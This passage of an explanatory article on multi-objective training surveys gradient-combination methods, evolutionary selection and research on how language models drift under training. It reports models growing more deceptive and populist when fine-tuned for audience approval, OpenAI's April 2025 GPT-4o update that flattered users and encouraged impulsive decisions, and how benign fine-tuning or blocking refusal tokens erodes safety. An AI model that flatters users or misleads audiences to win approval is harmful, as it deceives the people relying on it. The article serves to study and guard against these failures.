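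They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to using a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. In the example above, its update before averaging is (2, 3), which equals 1.25 times the brevity gradient plus 3 times the correctness gradient. A weighted sum with those weights would take the same step. PCGrad can therefore outperform fixed weights only if changing the weights during training helps, or if the designers chose poor fixed weights.

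Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested that possibility at Google. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace the Pareto front that fixed weights could reach. Every special method reached a point on that front rather than beyond it. The weights that the methods implicitly used barely changed in most runs.

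Xin and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had found gains because they compared new methods with poorly tuned weighted sums. Changing which few learning rates were tried affected results six to seven times as much as changing the random starting point, so repeating a run several times would not have exposed the problem. They also suggested that the extra computing time would be better used to train a deeper model on a weighted sum. Computing separate gradients cut training from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Such a model, four times as deep, trained at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both languages.

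Fixed weights have a proven limit, because no weighted sum can reach solutions inside a dent in the Pareto front. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such dents are common in simple linear networks too small to do every task well. They trained a tiny network on data from a robot arm to predict the forces at three joints, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered around solutions that predicted one or two of the forces well and the rest poorly. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the 100,000 sets of weights had reached.

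This does not contradict the 2022 studies. In the same analysis, a network with enough capacity can do every task as well as possible at once, so there is no trade-off that weighting the tasks could fail to reach. The proofs cover only linear networks at two extremes of size, and the three tasks in the experiment shared a single hidden unit. Hu, Xian and colleagues call the earlier experimental findings valuable and ask for a theory to explain them.

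Later work suggests that the relative size of the tasks' gradients matters more than conflict between them. *AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the best ones gave the tasks gradients of similar size.

The most direct evidence for language models comes from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*. Their method handles conflicting gradients in the same way as PCGrad, but it also adjusts gradients that agree. If one is much longer than the other, ORPG reduces the imbalance without changing the overall length of the step. For gradients with lengths of 16 and 1, for example, it moves the ratio from 16:1 towards 4:1, and goes further the more closely the two directions agree. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness, with three runs per method, and scored the answers with learned reward models:

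| Combining the gradients | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 |
| Balancing sizes only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG (balancing sizes and resolving conflicts) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

PCGrad and CAGrad did no better than a plain sum, as the critics of 2022 would have predicted. PCGrad had nothing to correct because the two gradients never conflicted during those runs. Balancing the gradients' sizes gave most of the improvement. RACO's gains on summaries may be because the preferences in that task conflict in most of the data.

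Fang and colleagues repeated the mathematics problem with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They gave correctness priority, so when the gradients conflicted, ORPG removed the part of the length gradient that opposed correctness and left the correctness gradient unchanged. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points to 66.7%, and responses became 19% shorter. GRPO, GDPO and a variant of GDPO shortened responses further, but their accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. These results do not isolate the effect of handling gradients separately, because ORPG also compared lengths only among correct responses, which works much like a conditional reward. Removing only the conflict rule lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so protecting correctness helped somewhat.

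The evidence so far suggests the critics were right that resolving conflicts seldom improves on a good weighted sum, at least where conflicts are rare. An equal sum is riskier because a reward with a much larger gradient can dominate the update. Kurin and colleagues acknowledged that an equal sum might do worse in settings they had not tested. Because balancing the gradients is itself a way of choosing weights, a developer who searched for the best fixed weights might recover much of the gain that Fang and colleagues found over an equal sum.

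## Selecting among candidates: evolution, competition and release decisions

A gradient shows how each parameter affects the score, so a training program can change some parts of a model more than others. Selection needs only one score per finished candidate, and it keeps or discards each candidate whole. Developers can therefore select on almost anything they can observe, such as the result of a user trial, without knowing why one version did better. But they also get all of the winner's other properties, including ones that nobody scored.

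Suppose the makers of the appliance assistant build several new versions every week and keep the most accurate. They don't score honesty, and each week's winner is equally likely to be two percentage points more honest or two points less honest than the last. After 20 weeks, honesty will typically have moved up or down by about nine points (2 × √20), although nobody selected for or against it. If random changes damage honesty more often than they improve it, it will mostly drift down.

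### One generation of NSGA-II

Evolutionary algorithms apply selection repeatedly. The program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, and uses a fixed rule to decide which ones survive. The best-known algorithm of this kind for several objectives is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. It needs no weights. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, set out one generation, which starts with N candidates:

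1. The program produces N offspring by combining parts of two parents and making small random changes. One way to choose a parent, which *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) describes, is to draw two candidates at random and take the better one.
2. It pools parents and offspring and sorts them into fronts. The first front is the pool's Pareto front. The program sets its members aside, calls the Pareto front of the rest the second front, and so on.
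3. It fills the N places in the next generation with whole fronts, best first, until it reaches a front that doesn't fit.
4. From that front it keeps the candidates with the most space around them.

The program measures the space around each candidate by its crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the front by score and gives the highest and lowest candidates an infinite distance, so they normally survive. For every other candidate, it divides the gap between its two neighbours' scores by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. It then adds up the results for all the objectives.

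Here is an invented pool of eight candidates competing for four places:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Honesty | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | First | Infinite |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | First | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | First | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | First | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | First | Infinite |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Second | – |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Second | – |
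| 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Third | – |

The first front has five members, one too many, and candidate 3 has the least space around it. An equally weighted average would have ranked candidate 3 first, but NSGA-II discards it because it is designed to keep a range of compromises for a person to choose from later. For the same reason, the algorithm can keep a balanced candidate that no weighted sum would select because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front.

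### When there are too many objectives

Dominance separates candidates well on two objectives and hardly at all on ten. If scores are random and independent, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 2 × (½)^m for m objectives. In a pool of 100 such candidates, the averages are:

| Objectives | Chance that one of a pair dominates the other | Candidates in the first front |
|---|---|---|
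| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 5 | 6% | 44 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 94 |

Real objectives are seldom independent, and conflicts between them make the problem worse. Zheng and Doerr cite experiments by Purshouse and Fleming in which the non-dominated share of the population quickly rose to 100%. A candidate that is narrowly the best on one minor objective and terrible on nine others then ranks equal to every other candidate in the first front, and the algorithm selects survivors only by their spacing.

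Spacing stops working too. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five candidates and four objectives:

| Candidate | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

NSGA-II would discard candidate T first, even though T is the only balanced candidate and is far from all the others, so a good measure of spacing should protect it. On the first objective, T's neighbours score 99 and 101, so it gets a distance of only 2/101. The same happens on the other three objectives, which gives T a total of 0.08, while every other candidate gets at least 1.98.

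The crowding distance handles each objective separately. With two objectives this does no harm, because sorting a front by one objective puts it in reverse order on the other, so neighbours on one are neighbours on both. With three or more, a candidate's neighbours on one objective can be far away on the rest. Zheng and Doerr proved that this can make NSGA-II miss a fixed fraction of the front for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with a large population. Their proof uses a very simple problem with three or more objectives, in which every possible solution is Pareto-optimal.

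Other algorithms avoid this failure. NSGA-III replaces the crowding distance with reference points spread across the objectives, and *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) keeps the original algorithm but corrects the distance. These changes improve the spread of the survivors, but they don't make dominance better at distinguishing good candidates from bad ones.

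### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection compares candidates on one objective at a time, rather than by total score or dominance. Researchers developed it for genetic programming, in which computer programs evolve to pass a set of test cases and each case is in effect an objective. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes the procedure. To choose each parent, the algorithm shuffles the cases and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first case. It then keeps only the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the cases run out. If several candidates remain, it picks one at random.

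Lexicase selection uses a strict priority order that changes with every choice. Among the four versions of the appliance assistant, it picks A whenever accuracy comes first and C whenever brevity does. If honesty comes first, A and B tie at 0.80, and the next objective decides between them: A wins on accuracy and B on brevity. All six orders are equally likely, so A becomes a parent half the time, C a third of the time and B a sixth. D is never selected because B dominates it. B remains a candidate as long as D does, and the first objective on which B is better eliminates D. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) proves that lexicase never selects a dominated candidate.

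Lexicase often keeps specialists, which do very well on some cases and badly on others. Helmuth and colleagues compare two programs on three test cases. The generalist has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5, a total of 27.5. The specialist has errors of 103, 1,000,000 (a penalty for crashing) and 0.01, a total of more than a million. Any method that selects by total error picks the generalist. Lexicase picks the specialist whenever the third case comes first, or one time in three. The specialist may have solved a part of the problem that the generalist has not, and its offspring can inherit that solution.

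Helmuth and colleagues tested whether specialists help by removing them from evolving populations of 1,000 programs on eight programming exercises. Before each round of parent selection, they ranked the population by total error and removed the worst 10% to 90%, depending on the run. On all eight exercises, lexicase found significantly fewer solutions as they removed more of the population. The removals made no significant difference on any exercise under tournament selection, which draws seven programs at random and takes the one with the lowest total error, because that method almost never picked those programs.

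In an earlier run that the team examined, 45 programs solved the problem in the same generation. All 45 had the same parent, which was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent was close to the bottom. A developer who discarded every candidate with a poor average would have discarded the parent and grandparent of all 45 solutions.

That is a reason to keep specialists during a search, but a finished program has to be a generalist because it has to pass every test. Lexicase is also poor at keeping compromises when scores are continuous and exact ties are rare. B would never become a parent if its honesty score were 0.79 instead of 0.80. A variant called epsilon-lexicase helps by treating small differences as ties. According to *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024), this variant beat NSGA-II on standard problems with five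 or more objectives, but sorting by dominance did better than lexicase on a problem with a vast number of contradictory objectives.

### Digital organisms that lose unused functions

NSGA-II and lexicase can protect an objective only if somebody measures it. Experiments in Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs, show how selection affects abilities that are not rewarded. Each program is a list of instructions, including those for copying itself. Copying sometimes introduces mutations, and each new copy replaces another program, so the fastest copiers take over. Programs can gain extra processing time by performing logic functions on pairs of binary numbers.

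In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) describes an experiment that she, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski published as a paper in 2007. They evolved ten generalist programs, each able to perform six to nine functions. From each generalist they started ten populations of 3,600 programs and rewarded only one function, EQU, which marks the positions where two numbers have the same digit. The generalists had performed EQU once per life cycle. After evolving under the new rule, most programs performed it tens or hundreds of times per cycle, and many had lost other functions.

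A program can lose a function because it copies itself faster without it. Performing the function may waste processing time, or its instructions may get in the way of a better EQU. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. A function can also disappear because nothing maintains it. In this process, called mutation accumulation, a mutation breaks the function without benefiting the program, and the broken version spreads by chance or alongside some useful mutation.

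These causes are hard to tell apart in nature, but Avida records every ancestor. Ostrowski traced the final programs back to their generalist ancestor and measured how each mutation that had ended a function affected fitness. Of 470 such mutations, 167 (36%) made the program fitter and 303 did not, so most functions were lost because selection no longer preserved them. Some were lost because losing them was beneficial, since mutations that ended a function were beneficial more often than other mutations in the same lineages (36% compared with 24%).

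Only 7 of the 100 populations lost every unrewarded function. All ten populations descended from one generalist kept the function OR, and all ten from another kept both OR and AND. To check whether there had been too little time or too few mutations to remove the remaining functions, Ostrowski took the generalist whose descendants had kept the most and ran ten more populations from it with no rewards at all, not even for EQU. These populations lost every function.

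The surviving functions shared code with EQU. Ostrowski disabled the instructions of each generalist one at a time and recorded which functions stopped working. In the generalist whose descendants all kept OR, EQU also needed every instruction that OR needed, so no single mutation could break OR and leave EQU intact. Across all ten generalists, functions that shared all their instructions were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell quickly as the number of unshared instructions rose.

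An ability that nobody scores is therefore least likely to be lost when a scored ability depends on it. For example, the appliance assistant's accuracy may depend on its habit of checking the manual.

This protection is weaker when selection actively opposes the function. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) took pairs of functions that shared code, rewarded one, and took processing time away from programs that performed the other. For most pairs, the programs improved at the rewarded function and lost the penalized one. But some populations kept performing the logic function AND despite the penalty, because it was tied to another function, EQU.

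Living organisms also lose abilities in both ways. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) reviews a long-running experiment in which separate populations of *E. coli* live on glucose alone. The populations lost similar abilities, which suggested that trade-offs were the cause, since chance damage would probably have affected different abilities in each. But the simulations in *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* produced specialists without any trade-off, so the existence of a specialist doesn't prove that a generalist was impossible. In those simulations, adapting to a common environment interfered with adapting to an equally good but rarer one.

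### Language models competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests how a language model's truthfulness changes when researchers fine-tune it on whichever of two messages an audience prefers. The title is the paper's term for competitive success gained by sacrificing alignment.

El and Zou used two open models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three tasks were to write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. They trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on another 1,024.

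For every item, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who commented on both messages and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trained on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The model was instructed to be truthful, but the audience's choice, which determined the score, did not depend on whether a message matched its source.

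Simulated audiences then compared the trained models with the original ones, where 50% would mean no improvement:

| Task | Model | Win rate, rejection fine-tuning | Win rate, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

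To measure misconduct, a larger model, GPT-4o, answered a yes-or-no question about each message. The shares that it flagged, averaged over three runs, were:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
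| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter with text feedback even as its posts became more popular.

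The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which look large because most of the rates are low. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. The largest increase, 189% for Qwen's social media disinformation, is about three more posts per hundred.

Some of the headline claims also combine results from different models or methods. The summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama gained the 6.3 points with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Simulated people made the choices counted as sales and votes.

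El and Zou checked one result with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgements, or 56.2%, nearly the same as the 55.9% in simulation. This supports the simulation as a measure of persuasion, at least for sales. It isn't evidence about deception, because participants only said which pitch made them more likely to buy. The result is also less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the significance test treats all 925 judgements as independent, although each person made about 25.

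The simulated audience also represents the public poorly in other ways. Some of its members were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Real customers can look up a product or complain about a false claim, which El and Zou acknowledge might discourage fabrication. They repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again rose, by averages of 18% and 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases.

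The automated judge also has limits. Its test for disinformation checks only whether a message contains figures missing from the source. This catches a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had "at least 78", but misses any falsehood without a number. In a check against human labels, the judge recognised eight of ten misleading sales pitches and wrongly flagged none of ten honest ones. Ten honest examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be as high as the whole rate measured for Qwen before training. The judge also missed four of ten messages that encouraged unsafe acts.

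It is also unclear how much of the misconduct was needed to win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although its win rate barely changed. Because the baseline is the untrained model, the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing winners from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own messages. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two. The most secure conclusion is that an instruction to be truthful did not reliably keep these models truthful when the training signal did not depend on whether they were truthful.

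### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar had happened a few months earlier in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

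OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

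Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the other rewards give them 0.5 and 0.8. The candid answer has the higher total as long as the main reward has more than 60% of the weight. If the main reward starts with 100% and three changes each take away 15 percentage points, the candid answer still scores higher after any one change, when the main reward has 85%, but the flattering answer scores higher after all three, when it has 55%. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

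OpenAI had reviewed the update before release. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the test and trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

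The user trial could not have given much warning, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal the company had just added to training. A model that has learned to get good ratings will do well in such a trial, whether it gets them by being useful or by flattering people.

### Deciding whether to release

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or an expert's judgement and the user trial looks good. In effect, this sets a minimum standard for behaviour. Developers should set such standards before they see any results, because afterwards they can usually find a weighting of the objectives that favours the version they want, as with the bluffing assistant C.

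The floors should apply to the exact version that users will get. OpenAI's changes had each passed separately, and the failure appeared only when they were combined.

Choosing among many versions also makes it more likely that one will meet a minimum requirement by luck. Suppose a company requires a score of at least 70% on an honesty test and has 20 versions whose true score is 68%. If the test has a typical error of two points, each version has about a 16% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 97%. The company should test the chosen version again on new questions, where it again has only a 16% chance of passing by luck.

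At least one of the deciding tests should use a signal that played no part in training or in choosing the version. For El and Zou's sales models, that would mean checking each claim against the product description as well as asking customers which pitch they prefer. For GPT-4o, it would have meant measuring flattery directly. This doesn't settle which properties to test, but a company can at least check whether its tests measure only what it already rewarded.

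A company should agree in advance how testers' doubts will affect a release. An expert who reports that a model feels wrong has no number to set against a successful trial, and will usually lose the argument on launch day. One workable rule is to delay the release until someone has turned the report into a test and run it on both the old and new versions.

Some losses will still go undetected before release, so developers should release new versions to a few users first and keep the old version ready. OpenAI could roll back its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the previous version still existed and the flattery was obvious within a weekend. Slower harms, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on the model, might not show up until long after the release was complete.

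## Training further without wearing away earlier objectives

Training usually continues after release. The company may fine-tune its appliance assistant on new product data every few months, and if a model's parameters are public, other developers can fine-tune it too. Each round can weaken something an earlier round achieved, even when the new data is harmless.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on 100 school mathematics problems. Another model then scored its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average score rose from 1.24 before the training to 3.42 after it. Training instead on 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests raised the average to 3.98, so the increase from the mathematics problems was about 80% as large.

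Other models deteriorated much less. Training on the same mathematics problems raised a Llama model's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained a larger Qwen model to sort 5,000 news articles by topic, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose only from 7% to 8%.

### Why unrelated training does damage

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its arithmetic can also change its answers to other requests. The mathematics examples contain no refusals, so training on them does not reinforce refusing.

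Refusals may be especially fragile because they depend on a few words. Wang and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its untuned version and listed the 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", whose probabilities differed most on harmful prompts. When they blocked those tokens in the untuned model, it complied with 41.5% of harmful requests, up from 33.5%. Making the tokens more probable cut the rate to 0.5%. The same changes to random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

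Safety training can damage general ability in the same way, since its examples give the model little practice at other tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that, besides interference between parameters, poor training data can lower ability, and so can teaching the model to refuse too readily.

### Measuring the alignment tax

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as a difference in test scores:

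tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on safety examples. Its safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, doubled from 44.8% to 90.5%, and its general scores changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 8.07 |
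| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 2.54 |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 1.50 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 0.43 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 0 |
| Average | 56.94 | 53.68 | 3.26 |

The measured tax depends heavily on which tests the developers choose. Someone who measured only science would report no tax. A small drop in points can also be a large relative loss. The model lost only 2.54 points on SimpleQA, but that was three-quarters of its correct answers. And one can't tell from a lower score whether the model has lost the knowledge or has stopped showing it.

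### How training can bend towards safety

Training on a few arithmetic problems can have a surprisingly large effect on safety. Suppose safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with seven billion parameters, where a direction is a particular combination of parameter changes. On average, a random update would put only one seven-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Springer and colleagues tried to explain why real training does more damage than this suggests.

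Their theory assumes that safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, and that the first fine-tuning updates almost entirely avoid those directions. It also assumes that the fine-tuning loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is curved in a way that turns later updates towards them.

An example with two parameters illustrates the effect. Changing x improves the model's mathematics, and changing y damages its safety. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.02xy. At the start, changing y has no effect on this loss, so training moves only along x. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss, and the path begins to curve. After a training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.01t². If the safety loss is 50y², it grows as 0.005t⁴:

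| Training time | Movement in the sensitive direction | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Each time the training time doubles, the safety loss becomes sixteen times as large.

In a model with many parameters, the total change after a short time t is approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. Movement in those directions therefore grows with t², and because the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Springer and colleagues' lower bound is, to leading order, γ²t⁴/8, where γ measures how strongly the curvature pushes training into the sensitive directions. In the example, γ is 0.2.

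If the updates pointed partly into sensitive directions from the start, the loss would grow with t², so doubling the time would quadruple it. A loss that grows with t⁴ is harder to notice early but later rises much faster. Springer and colleagues suggest this is why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

### Assumptions and tests

The theory is highly idealised. It assumes that the starting model already behaves perfectly on the safety task, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. It also assumes that training moves continuously down the gradient, whereas real training takes finite steps on random batches. The result covers only a short period near the start. The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only where all three conditions hold.

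The proof also has a gap. Its formula for the safety loss has an error that may be as large as a multiple of t³, and early in training t³ is larger than t⁴. The fourth-power law therefore follows only if the error is smaller than the proof shows.

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by calculating gradients on 100 safe answers. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 sensitive directions, so the method guaranteed some of this concentration.

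They also calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the final parameter change lies in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful examples scored higher than ordinary material. The score missed one harmful selection of ordinary instructions and did not reliably predict harm under LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

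Neither test measured the curvature condition, because that would have taken too much computing, or checked whether the loss grew with the fourth power of time. A high overlap score could equally come from training that moved in the sensitive directions from the first step. The experiments support the idea that safety depends on a few directions, but they don't establish that curvature causes the damage.

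### Mixing in earlier data

The most common defence is replay, in which developers mix some of the earlier training data into the new data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that a mixture containing only 1% original data stopped models from getting worse at predicting the original text.

Replay can also speed up training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes very small models that learned English and then Spanish. With larger training steps, they learned Spanish faster but normally forgot more English, and replay prevented most of that extra forgetting. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replay also helped models learn the new task, as much as having 1.87 times the new data for following instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

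These experiments measured how well the models predicted text, and a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can still predict ordinary text well. To preserve refusals, developers would probably have to replay safety examples, which a company fine-tuning somebody else's model may not have.

Replay also has mixed results. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that in models with one billion parameters, replay alone barely improved the balance between learning a new task and keeping an earlier skill. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved it considerably.

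### Penalising change

A KL penalty needs no earlier data, only a copy of the earlier model. Wang and colleagues tested several versions on a mixture of 4,500 news articles and 500 examples of compliance with harmful requests. This is a harder test than harmless data. They measured accuracy on the news task and compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench:

| Training | News accuracy | Harmful compliance |
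|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| No penalty | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL penalty on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| The same, with more weight on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| The same, with a corrected reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |

The ordinary penalty, which compares the new model with the original at each word of the training example, prevented only a quarter of the damage. Concentrating it on words used in refusals helped, but correcting the original model's predictions helped most. Partway through a harmful answer, the original model also becomes less likely to refuse, so staying close to it gives little protection. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by mixing in predictions that the original model made without seeing the prompt. Their final method fades out the correction later in each answer, which gave 13.5% on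 HarmBench but slightly better results on StrongREJECT.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many settings for each method. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on six older tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores substantially, especially after training on mathematics.

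A task with two correct answers shows why. Suppose the model gives one of them 40% of the time, the other 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers equally tends to keep their proportions, so the model ends up giving them 80% and 20% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the start. If the examples in supervised fine-tuning always use the rarer answer, the model ends up giving only that answer, a divergence of 2.30 nats. Both models are always correct, but the second has changed much more.

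Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. In a small network that classified images, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. (They measured the divergence from the old model to the new one, but the opposite order did nearly as well in the small network, at 93%.)

The choice of examples mattered more than the algorithm. The small network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that were as close as possible to its existing answers. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by having the model write its own training examples and keeping only the correct ones.

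None of the six older tests measured refusals, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) did, in models trained on mathematics or code. On average, the rate of harmful answers rose by 24.75 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The average fall in harmful answers is misleading because it comes entirely from two models that started from a mathematics model with very weak safety. In the other four models trained with reinforcement learning, harmful answers rose by about one to four points. The fairest comparison is between models that started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the largest set of harmful prompts, that starting model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. The rate was 15.7% after reinforcement learning, and 27.5% and 50.3% for the two models trained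 with supervised fine-tuning. Other groups had trained those two on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

Cho and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning leaves safety unchanged if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. But the proof treats each prompt separately, whereas a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which is why training on mathematics affects refusals.

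Learning from the model's own outputs may also reduce the alignment tax. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety training lowered a reasoning model's score on GPQA from 49.24% to 47.54%, while safety training with reinforcement learning left it at 49.68%.

### Projecting the gradient

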